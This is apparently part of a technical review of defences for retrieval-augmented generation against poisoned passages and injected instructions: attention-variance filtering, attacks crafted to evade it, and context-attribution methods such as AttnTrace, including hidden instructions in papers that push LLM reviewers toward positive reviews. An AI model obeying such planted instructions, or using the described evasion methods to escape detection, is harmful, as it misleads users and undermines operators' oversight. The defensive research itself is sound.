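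Models may not need passages to attend to one another to answer such questions. Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CAFE*, blocked attention between selected parts of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. Blocking attention between the two necessary passages barely changed the score, from 60.5 to 60.0. Blocking the question's attention to both passages lowered it to 29.5, close to the 23.0 that the model scored with no documents. The model apparently combined the facts after it reached the question, and SDAG doesn't block the question's attention to the passages. The test doesn't rule out that information passed between the two passages indirectly, through others in the prompt.

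Training can make attention between passages more useful. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on MuSiQue with either causal attention or two-way attention, which also lets earlier passages attend to later ones. Two-way attention raised accuracy from 58.1% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.5% to 65.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, though some of the gain may have come from two-way attention within each passage. Two-way attention would also let a poisoned passage influence all the others, wherever it appears.

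*Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a way to combine facts without attention between passages. The model processes each passage separately, and the system chooses which passage's prediction to follow at every token, so an answer can draw on several passages. The method is designed for speed rather than security. The choice depends partly on retrieval scores, which attackers already try to raise. Because the system follows one passage at a time, it also lacks the cap on each passage's influence that protects RobustRAG.

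## Detecting a poisoned passage by the attention it draws

SDAG and RobustRAG limit the harm a poisoned passage can do but do not identify the passage. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary and colleagues try to identify the passage by the attention it receives, then remove it before the model gives its final answer.

Suppose nine benign passages support one answer and one poisoned passage supports another. If the model gives the attacker's answer, the poisoned passage had far more influence than any other. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this much influence should leave a trace inside the model. If so, an attacker could make the passage harder to detect by reducing its influence, but it would then change fewer answers.

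### Why the influence might show

When a model copies an answer from its prompt, certain attention heads attend to the words they copy. A correct answer often appears in several benign passages, which split this attention, while the attacker's answer usually appears only in the poisoned passage. In a test question about how many central towers of the Sagrada Família are complete, a few tokens stating the false number drew more attention than many of the benign passages did in total. Across successful attacks on two models, the most-attended token in a poisoned passage received about 2.6 to 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a benign one.

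The argument is weaker when the benign passages don't answer the question. A poisoned passage then has no competing answers and can determine the model's answer without unusual influence. If the model attends to a passage because it is copying from it, concentrated attention is a sign that only one passage contains an answer, whether true or false.

### The detection game

Choudhary and colleagues define how well an attack hides by means of a game between an arbiter, an attacker and a defender:

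1. The arbiter picks a question and retrieves k passages from the clean corpus.
2. The attacker, who knows the whole system, writes poisoned passages, up to a fixed fraction ε of k. The arbiter adds them to the corpus and retrieves again.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets of passages, in random order.
4. The defender guesses which set contains the poison.

The defender's advantage is

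advantage = |probability of a correct guess − 1/2|

Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a defender who is always right has an advantage of 0.5. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing time (formally, polynomial time) has an advantage greater than τ. One detector with an advantage greater than τ is therefore enough to show that an attack is not τ-stealthy, but evading one detector does not show that an attack is stealthy, because another detector may still catch it.

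The game is easier than real detection because the defender can compare the poisoned set with a clean set for the same question. In a deployed system, the defender has only one set and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it.

### The passage attention score

To calculate the score, the defender runs the model and records the attention from each token of its response to each token of the prompt, averaged over all layers and heads. The score of a passage is then

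score = sum of the attention from all response tokens to the α most-attended tokens in the passage

The normalised passage attention score expresses this as a percentage of the total for all retrieved passages:

normalised score = 100 × score of the passage / sum of the scores of all k passages

If a passage scores 0.6 and the ten passages together score 2.0, its normalised score is 30%. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and a version that counts every token, which gives the passage attention share. Counting only a few tokens stops a long passage from getting a high score by adding up many small weights.

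In the game, the defender calculates the variance of the normalised scores in each set and picks the set with the higher variance. A clean set should have low variance because its passages receive similar amounts of attention.

### The Attention-Variance Filter

The filter applies the same idea to a single set of passages:

1. Sort the passages by attention, to reduce the effect of their original positions.
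2. Run the model on the sorted passages and calculate the variance of their normalised scores.
3. If the variance is at or below a threshold, keep all the remaining passages and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the highest score. Return to step 2 unless the filter has already removed the fraction ε.

The model then answers from the passages that remain. With ten passages and ε set to 10%, the filter can remove only one. The operator has to choose ε without knowing how many passages an attacker has planted. Sorting, scoring and answering can each require a run of the model, which is far fewer than RobustRAG needs for ten passages.

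To set the threshold, Choudhary and colleagues ran Llama 2 on clean passages for questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about current news. They took the mean variance plus one standard deviation, which came to 26.2, and used this value for every model and dataset.

With ten passages, the average score is always 10%. If one passage has a score of p and the other nine are equal, the population variance is

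variance = (p − 10)² / 9

A passage at 30% gives 400/9, or about 44, so the filter removes it. A passage at 22% gives 144/9, or 16, so it stays. The limit is about 25.4%. (Software that calculates the sample variance would put it at 24.6%.)

A high variance doesn't require a single dominant passage. If five relevant passages each have 15.2% and five irrelevant ones each have 4.8%, the variance is 27 and the filter removes one of the relevant passages. This usually does no harm, since four others remain. It may help to explain why the filter often removed passages from clean sets. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over two models and three datasets, along with the limit from the formula above:

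| Threshold | Highest score one passage can have | Clean sets that lost a passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.5% | 33% |
| 26.2 | 25.4% | 24% |
| 30 | 26.4% | 21% |
| 40 | 29.0% | 17% |

In a test on multiple-choice questions, attack success and accuracy changed little for thresholds between 10 and 40, so the exact value may not matter much. But the filter removes a passage from a quarter of clean sets, so a removal can't reliably signal an attack. If one question in a hundred were attacked, the filter would remove a passage from about 24 clean sets for each attack.

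### How often it finds the poison

Choudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and a DeepSeek reasoning model. Four of the five attacks, including PoisonedRAG, used false content, and the other used an injected instruction. Each dataset supplied 100 questions. In the main tests, the model received ten passages, with one poisoned passage in a random position. The researchers put the poisoned passage directly into the retrieved set.

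In the detection game, the defender identified the poisoned set 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure covers only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system. Averaging the published results for the four open models on three datasets shows that the score's version mattered:

| Tokens counted in each passage | PoisonedRAG | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 most-attended | 67% | 86% |
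| 10 most-attended | 70% | 86% |
| All | 82% | 81% |

Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false content twice in each PoisonedRAG passage to strengthen the attack, which also made the passages easier to detect. They averaged about 390 characters, twice the length of the benign ones. Counting every token lowered detection of the instruction passages, which were no longer than the benign ones on most questions. Length may therefore explain much of the rise from 67% to 82% for PoisonedRAG, so 67% is the fairer estimate.

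Results for individual models and datasets ranged from 41% to 99%. The lowest result was for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, where the attack succeeded on only about 6–11% of questions, which left few cases to test.

The filter has a harder task than the defender in the game, since it must also identify which passage is poisoned. In tests on Mistral and Llama 2, it removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without the filter.

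*When Context Bites* provides separate evidence that poisoned passages concentrate attention. Its detector is a linear classifier trained on several measures of how attention is distributed over tokens and passages. The researchers replaced two of five benign passages with PoisonedRAG ones and tested Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets of questions that require combining facts. The AUROC was 0.83–0.93 when the detector used ten sampled answers per question and 0.80–0.88 when it used one. The measures divide a passage's attention by its length, which keeps long passages from scoring higher just because they are long but may favor short ones. The classifier was trained on examples of the same attack it had to detect, whereas the Attention-Variance Filter needs no examples of attacks.

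### Fewer successful attacks, at some cost in accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues report that, with the filter, attacks succeed on average 6.6% of the time on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 6.0% on ordinary RealtimeQA and 4.8% on Natural Questions. These figures match the averages obtained by taking the best of the three versions of the score for each model and attack. An operator has to choose a version in advance, so the fixed-version columns in the table below are more realistic. Those columns average the results for PoisonedRAG and the injected instruction over five models with Google search results, and over three models with Wikipedia.

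| Questions and source of passages | No filter | Filter, 5 tokens | Filter, all tokens | Filter, best version each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA multiple choice, Google | 24% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| RealtimeQA, Google | 33% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Natural Questions, Google | 22% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 73% | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 57% | 10% | 24% | 9% |

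The filter cut attack success by more than half in every row, but many more attacks still succeeded with Wikipedia passages than with Google results. The worst results came from Llama 2 with injected instructions. With every token counted, 44% of these attacks still succeeded on HotpotQA and 46% on Natural Questions.

The Wikipedia passages may have given less support to the correct answers. Without an attack, GPT-4o answered 61% of the Natural Questions items correctly from Google results and 47% from Wikipedia. Search results on a popular question also tend to repeat the same fact, which helps a filter that relies on attention being spread across benign passages.

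Choudhary and colleagues report an average loss of 4–6 percentage points in accuracy without an attack, but the loss varied widely. With the five-token score and Wikipedia passages, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 51% to 40% on HotpotQA. Counting every token left its accuracy unchanged on both, but stopped fewer injected instructions.

All these figures rely on string matching, so an answer that mentions the attacker's claim only to reject it counts as a successful attack and can't count as correct.

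The filter can also work alongside other defences. When Choudhary and colleagues removed a passage with the filter and then applied RobustRAG's keyword method, average attack success fell to 1.2%.

### A second model for closed systems

Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-4o don't reveal the attention weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore gave the same question and passages to Mistral-7B, calculated the scores from Mistral's attention, and used the filter to select which passage to remove. GPT-4o then answered from the remaining passages.

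Filtering with a stand-in model's attention works if passages that mislead the target model also attract the stand-in's attention. When the filter counted every token, average attack success on GPT-4o with Google results fell from 24% to 7%. For the four open models, where the filter could use the model's own attention, it fell from 27% to 7%. The stand-in's attention was therefore about as good at stopping these attacks as a model's own.

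However, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 5 to 7 points when there was no attack, compared with an average of about 3 points for the open models. Mistral may have attended heavily to some passages that GPT-4o needed.

The test used attacks that mislead many models. A passage written to affect only the closed model might draw little of Mistral's attention, in which case the filter would not remove it.

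### What the filter assumes

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions, including that the defender has access to attention weights, which a stand-in model can provide, and that the attack targets the content of the answer. An attacker who wants to change the answer's tone or extract private data might not need to concentrate attention on particular words. The researchers didn't test such attacks.

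The filter depends on the poisoned passages being a minority. When several of them share the attention, the variance falls, and the filter has more passages to find. When four of ten passages were poisoned and the filter was allowed to remove four, PoisonedRAG succeeded on about 33% of multiple-choice questions. Other detectors have a similar weakness. Dahal and Xiong tested one that uses retrieval scores instead of attention. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when the context contained one poisoned passage, but none when it contained five.

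The remaining assumption, probably the hardest to satisfy, is that the benign passages agree on the correct answer and at least two of them support it. Questions about obscure facts or very recent events may have only one useful passage, and multi-step questions often need a particular passage for each step.

Suppose only one passage in a clean set contains the answer. The model answers correctly, giving that passage 40% of its attention and spreading the rest evenly over the others. The variance of these percentages is 100, so the filter removes the only useful passage. The model must then answer from memory, guess or decline.

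An attack can make this worse. Suppose the correct passage gets 30% of the attention, the poisoned one gets 25%, and the other eight share the remaining 45% equally. The variance is about 78. The filter removes the correct passage because it has the highest score, then stops because it can remove only one. The poisoned passage is the only one left that answers the question.

If an attack fails, the filter could make it succeed by removing the passage that supplied the correct answer. The filter measures attention from the model's own response, and when the model's initial answer is correct, that attention may go mainly to the passage it came from. *When Context Bites* offers some reassurance, since its detector recognised poisoned sets even when the model had resisted the attack, so attention apparently doesn't always go mainly to the passage that supplied the answer.

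Attack success rose in a few of the tests by Choudhary and colleagues. For example, another attack that plants a single false passage succeeded against GPT-4o on 2.4% of Natural Questions items without the filter and 3.4–6.0% with it. The increase is small enough to be chance, but this problem would also raise attack success.

Overall success rates can hide such reversals. Dahal and Xiong found that a different filter, TrustRAG, removed the attacker's claim from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the claim still appeared in 60 of 100 answers. Most of the 20 new answers questioned the claim. Choudhary and colleagues report totals with and without their filter, which don't show how many attacks it prevented and how many it caused. Counting both would show how often the filter removes a lone correct passage.

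### Attacks designed to evade the filter

Choudhary and colleagues also built attacks designed to produce the attacker's answer while keeping the variance low. These succeeded on 10–35% of questions, depending on the test, and averaged 22%. Each test had only 20 questions, so the highest rate represents seven successes. The researchers favoured questions on which an ordinary attack had already worked, so these rates aren't comparable with the averages for all 100 questions.

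The attacker needed full access to the model and the exact benign passages the system would retrieve. Each question also needed a separate optimisation, which took 1.7 to 5.2 hours on average, depending on the model and dataset. Choudhary and colleagues conclude in their summary for the ICML conference that "cheap, effective attacks remain detectable".

A later attack casts doubt on that conclusion. *InceptionRAG* tested the filter with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator and two poisoned passages among ten. The table shows attack success without and with the filter:

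| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 32% → 17% | 76% → 49% | 51% → 37% |
| Injected instruction | 55% → 9% | 80% → 14% | 38% → 20% |
| InceptionRAG | 88% → 72% | 90% → 75% | 83% → 60% |

InceptionRAG needs no access to the model's weights and sends at most 25 queries for each target question. But it plants twice as many passages as the attacks in the main tests by Choudhary and colleagues, which makes them easier to hide. Two passages that draw equal attention can each receive about 20% of the total before the variance exceeds the filter's threshold of 26.2, so together they can receive about 40% without triggering the filter.

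The trade-off between influence and concealment may still apply to each passage separately, but it doesn't guarantee that a group of passages will look unusual. Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether an attack's trace could be too hard to detect in practice. Even PoisonedRAG, which isn't designed to hide the attention it draws, kept more than half its success rate in all three columns. The filter was much better at stopping the injected instruction.

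### Do attention-seeking passages expose themselves?

The filter may miss Eyes-on-Me, even though the attack optimises passages to attract attention. The filter averages over all heads, and Chen and colleagues estimate that Eyes-on-Me alters only 10–15% of them.

A simplified calculation shows how much the average can hide. Suppose there are ten passages, every head gives the same total attention to them, and 85% of heads spread it evenly. In the other 15%, the poisoned passage receives all of it. Its normalised score is then

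0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 100% = 23.5%

The variance is about 20, so the passage stays, even though more than one head in seven attends to no other passage.

In a real model, heads differ in how much attention they give to retrieved text. Many put most of their weight on an attention sink and so contribute little to the score. If the targeted heads gave the passages twice as much attention as the other heads did, the poisoned passage would score about 33% and the filter would remove it. Timing also matters, because Eyes-on-Me targets attention at the last token of the prompt, whereas the filter adds up attention over the whole response.

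Chen and colleagues ran a direct test with 35 sets of optimised tokens on MS MARCO. They calculated the variance of the normalised scores for clean sets and for sets containing an attack:

| Passages | Variance |
|---|---|
| Benign only | 0.0657 |
| With an Eyes-on-Me passage, template bait | 0.0649 |
| With an Eyes-on-Me passage, model-written bait | 0.0644 |

The attack slightly lowered the variance, so a filter that flags high variance would have missed it. If the result is right, a passage can be designed to draw attention without this method detecting it.

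However, the figures are hard to reconcile with the original filter. If the scores are fractions, a variance of 0.0657 equals 657 in the percentage units Choudhary and colleagues use, about 25 times their threshold. In a set of five passages, one benign passage would have to receive about 71% of the attention to produce that variance. If the scores are percentages, the passages typically differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Neither pattern resembles the clean sets Choudhary and colleagues used to choose their threshold, so the two groups may have calculated the score differently.

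The test also didn't include any attack that the filter is known to detect. If Chen and colleagues had included ordinary PoisonedRAG passages and found a clear rise in variance, the lack of a rise for Eyes-on-Me would be much more convincing. They don't report how often the filter removed the poisoned passage or how often the attack succeeded afterwards, and no other published test appears to include those figures.

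A better detector might average attention over only the heads that carry retrieved text into the answer. Hung and colleagues' detector for injected instructions improved when it used a few selected heads instead of all heads. For Eyes-on-Me, the defender would need to monitor some of the heads that the attacker targets. An attacker who knew which heads the defender monitored could try to raise attention in other heads, but the attack would be weaker if the other heads had less effect on the answer.

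## Tracing a harmful answer back to its source

An investigator who starts from a known bad answer has an easier task than a filter, which has to screen every set of passages. A user may have reported the answer, or a fact-checking system may have flagged it. The operator then wants to know which passages produced it, to delete them and find out who added them. Bad answers can also occur without an attack. Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit.

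Context attribution, or context traceback, is the task of finding the passages that caused a model's answer. These may differ from the passages that support it. For example, if a model answers by misreading an accurate passage, that passage causes the answer without supporting it.

### Removing passages and measuring the change

The obvious test, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time:

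score of a passage = P(answer | all passages) − P(answer | all passages except this one)

One test removes each passage in turn and scores it by how much the probability of the model repeating the bad answer drops. This test can miss the source when several passages support the same answer. Suppose passages A and B both name the wrong chief executive. The false answer has a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains either passage or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing A leaves the probability at 0.9 because B is still there, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason, and the test identifies neither passage as a source. An attacker who plants five PoisonedRAG passages for a question creates this situation without any extra effort.

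The opposite test gives the model one passage at a time. It identifies A and B but fails when an answer needs two passages together, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie".

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases. A passage's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the probability, averaged over every possible order of adding the passages. Passage A raises the probability by 0.8 if it comes before B and by nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.4.

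*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores sources by testing random subsets of them. It includes each source with a probability of one half, records how likely the language model is to produce the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds from which sources are present, and each source's weight in that model is its score. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, since only a few sources usually matter. In the paper's tests, ContextCite ranked an injected instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

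The table shows the results of these methods on the example, using plain probabilities and a linear fit with no penalty. Each single-passage score is the increase in probability compared with a prompt that has no passages.

| Method | Either of two passages is enough | Any of five is enough | Two passages are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One passage at a time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
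| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Linear fit to random subsets | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If five passages are each enough to produce the harmful answer, only one random subset in 32 leaves out all five, so the linear fit has few examples of what happens without them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when many sources contain the same information.

Computing exact Shapley values for a long context takes far too many runs of the model. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of passages. To find five passages among 50, it splits the context into eight groups of six or seven, estimates a Shapley value for each group and keeps the five with the highest values. It then halves those groups and repeats the process until each contains one passage. It also averages only roughly the largest fifth of a group's contributions,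 because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds nothing until the other facts are present.

When TracLLM uses exact Shapley values, it provably finds every passage responsible for an answer if any one of them is enough to produce it or if all of them are needed. The investigator must also ask for at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof does not cover an answer that needs any two of three passages.

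### How AttnTrace uses attention

All these methods run the model many times, but a single run gives attention weights for every passage. The simplest attention score for a passage is the average attention weight from the answer's tokens to the passage's tokens, over all layers and heads. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with this score in *AttnTrace*. Most of a passage's attention goes to a few tokens, often full stops, and the rest is mainly noise. Attention also spreads across passages when several of them support the same answer.

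AttnTrace addresses both problems:

1. Draw a random 40% of the passages.
2. Give the model these passages followed by the bad answer, and record the attention from the answer to each passage. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. Score each passage by the average attention on its five most-attended tokens.
4. Repeat this for 30 random subsets and average the scores.

The investigator then examines the passages with the highest scores, normally five.

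Suppose a poisoned passage has 100 tokens, of which five have an attention weight of 0.02 each and the rest 0.0001. Its average over all tokens is 0.0011, so a benign passage with a weight of 0.0012 on every token would rank above it. Averaging only the top five tokens gives the poisoned passage 0.02 and the benign one 0.0012. The Attention-Variance Filter can also be set to count only a few tokens, but it processes all the passages together.

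The published formula adds noise by dividing each passage's total by 30, even though the passage appears in only about 12 of the subsets. A passage that happens to be drawn 15 times therefore gets a higher score than an identical one drawn 9 times.

### Why attention spreads out

Wang and colleagues support the second step of their argument with a proof about a single attention head. Suppose m tokens in the context favour the bad answer, and the gap between their highest and lowest scores before the softmax is Δ. The largest weight that any of them can have is then limited:

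largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) × e^(−Δ))

If the scores are equal, the limit is 1/m, or 50% for two tokens and 20% for five. If five tokens have a gap of 2, the limit is 65%. The proof goes on to limit the gap itself:

Δ ≤ length of the query × √(2mλ / d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and λ is the largest variance of the m keys in any direction. Passages written to produce the same answer tend to have similar keys, so λ is usually small.

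The combined limit falls as m grows only if the keys are similar enough. If the query's length times √(λ/d) stays at 1, the limit rises from 88% for two tokens to 91% for ten. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. As they replaced more benign HotpotQA passages with poisoned ones, keeping the context the same length, the highest weight on a poisoned token fell steadily.

Lower weights alone don't explain why a poisoned passage would rank below a benign one. Within one head, the ratio between two passages' weights depends only on their own scores, so removing other passages doesn't change it if those scores stay the same. Subsets may help because attention is averaged over heads. Suppose one head copies the false answer and splits its attention equally among five poisoned passages, giving each 20%. Another head gives 25% to an irrelevant passage and the rest to an attention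 sink. Averaged over the two heads, the irrelevant passage ranks first. In a subset with the irrelevant passage and only two of the poisoned ones, the first head gives each poisoned passage 50%, while the second head barely changes because most of its attention goes to the sink, so the poisoned passages rank first.

### Results on planted text

In the main tests, Llama-3.1-8B read 50 retrieved passages per question, five of them poisoned using PoisonedRAG, and each method flagged five passages as suspects. Precision (the share of flagged passages that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned passages that were flagged) were almost identical. The last column shows precision for an injected instruction placed five times in long documents from MuSiQue.

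| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per HotpotQA case | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 27.1 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 145.5 | 0.68 |
| ContextCite | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 170.2 | 0.72 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 135.3 | 0.94 |
| One passage at a time | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| Average attention | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
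| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 8.1 | 0.99 |

Leave-one-out performed as poorly as expected from the example. On HotpotQA, AttnTrace reached a precision and recall of 0.95 in about 8 seconds, while TracLLM reached 0.80 in 135 seconds. On the long documents, AttnTrace took 19–44 seconds and TracLLM took 359–645.

However, AttnTrace has stronger competitors than TracLLM on this kind of attack. Giving the model one passage at a time was nearly as accurate as TracLLM and faster than AttnTrace. RAGOrigin, a method designed for RAG that scores each passage independently, reached 0.97 on HotpotQA in 4.1 seconds. But when the attacker split an instruction into four fragments across a MuSiQue document, RAGOrigin found only 37% of the malicious pieces, while AttnTrace found 87%.

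Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace on 15 attacks, including several kinds of injected instructions, passages that make a model refuse to answer, and poisoned memories in an AI agent. With three malicious texts in each context, recall was between 0.89 and 1.00. Deleting the five texts it flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from 32–93% to 7% or less.

An investigator can trace an answer without access to the model that gave it. AttnTrace ran Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-5's answers and the original context, and found 92% of the pieces containing injected instructions and 97% of the PoisonedRAG passages.

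AttnTrace can also shorten the text that a detector has to check. On long MuSiQue documents, Attention Tracker detected a basic injected instruction with an AUROC of 0.70. When it checked only the three pieces that AttnTrace ranked highest, its AUROC rose to 0.95.

### An attack aimed at AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues built an attack designed to produce a chosen answer while keeping the model's attention to the malicious text low. The attack had full access to the model and placed one malicious text after ten benign passages. It produced the chosen answer on 94–98% of 50 questions, but AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first in every successful case. When the attack aimed only for low attention, it succeeded on 28% or 62% of questions, depending on the version, and AttnTrace still found the text every time.

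This supports Choudhary and colleagues' argument that a single influential passage is hard to hide. It is less informative about attackers who plant several passages, as InceptionRAG does. The attack's objective was also only an approximation of the score that AttnTrace calculates, so an attack with a closer approximation might do better.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some conferences now use language models in peer review. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a model write a review of every submission. Wang and colleagues cite an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that researchers from 14 universities had put instructions in their papers telling a model to write only a positive review. They hid the text from human readers by making it white or tiny, but software that extracts text from a PDF still picks it up.

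Wang and colleagues took one such paper from the internet and asked GPT-4o-mini to review it. The review strongly recommended acceptance. They then divided the paper's 18,350 words into 100-word pieces and ran AttnTrace with Llama-3.1-8B. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and gave the highest score to the piece containing the hidden instruction.

This is a single case, and the instruction was easy to recognise once someone looked at the extracted text. They also don't report what the model wrote with the instruction removed, so it isn't certain that the instruction caused the recommendation, although the model might well have been less enthusiastic without it.

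### Learning how much each head should count

AttnTrace treats all heads equally, even though only a small share of them copy text from the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that learns a coefficient for each head:

score of a source = sum over heads of (coefficient × attention from the answer to the source)

To learn the coefficients, they masked random parts of the context and adjusted each coefficient until the scores predicted how the answer's probability changed. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run.

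AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the text about as well as ContextCite did with many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task being tested. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence in ordinary answers, but a plain average can hide it.

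In tests by Wang and colleagues, AT2 beat average attention on injected instructions in MuSiQue, with a precision of 0.87 against 0.77. It did worse on PoisonedRAG passages from HotpotQA, at 0.66 against 0.75. The researchers suggest that the important attention heads differ between tasks and that AT2 still performs worse when attention spreads over several passages. Combining AT2's coefficients with AttnTrace's random subsets might help to tell these explanations apart.

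### Does attention measure influence in ordinary answers?

Planted text makes scoring easy because researchers know which passages are poisoned. The attacker's answer is false, so the model probably didn't memorise it, and usually only the poisoned passages contain it. Almost any method that looks for passages supporting the answer could therefore do well. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen-2-7B to cite its sources on HotpotQA, 92% of the passages it cited were poisoned, compared with 89% of those identified by TracLLM and 99% for AttnTrace. High precision on PoisonedRAG therefore doesn't show that a method finds the passages that influenced the answer rather than those that merely support it. Injected instructions are a better test, since asking the model for citations found few of them.

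Researchers can test a method on ordinary answers by removing random sets of passages and checking whether the method's scores predict the changes in the answer's probability, but Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace only on attacks. In the *ContextCite* experiments, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but much worse on Phi-3-mini, so its reliability depends on the model.

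Removing a passage is also an imperfect test of whether it influenced the answer. If a model has memorised a fact, removing the passage that states it may not change the answer, so the passage looks irrelevant. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on documents that later supplied half the passages in their prompts. They compared how ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods ranked the passages before and after this training. The rankings overlapped by only 0.34–0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

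The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of the two methods. TracLLM had done better on the planted passages, but on ordinary HotpotQA answers from Llama-3-8B, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects of random removals, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite. Trinh and colleagues point out that this correlation favours ContextCite because it fits its scores to random removals.

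In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) give the most direct recent comparison of attention with intervention. They replaced single words in Wikipedia paragraphs and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. Their attention score is based on the strongest single route through the layers from a word to the answer. Each link on the route has a resistance of 1 divided by its strength, so a link of strength 0.01 adds 100. A word with a low total resistance gets a high score.

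In Qwen3-1.7B, this score correlated at 0.63 with the effect of one random replacement, and the effects of two random replacements correlated with each other at 0.67. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.63. Attention therefore predicted the effect of changing a word almost as well as a second random replacement did.

Two older methods, attention rollout and attention flow, add up all the routes instead. They did much worse, with correlations of at most 0.37, because they mostly measured how early a word appeared. Earlier words have far more routes to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

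Jin and colleagues used prompts of at most 307 tokens. For the Wikipedia questions, they used only correct one-word answers copied from the text. A RAG prompt with 50 passages is far longer, and the model's answer may paraphrase several passages or come from what the model learned in training.

It is hard to detect when a model has answered from memory. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that such an answer can look exactly like one taken from a retrieved passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.67. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the context raised the AUROC to 0.79.

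An investigator can still use attention to pick out suspect passages and then remove them all at once. If the answer changes, at least one of them probably mattered. If it stays the same, the answer may have come from the model's training or from a remaining passage with the same information.
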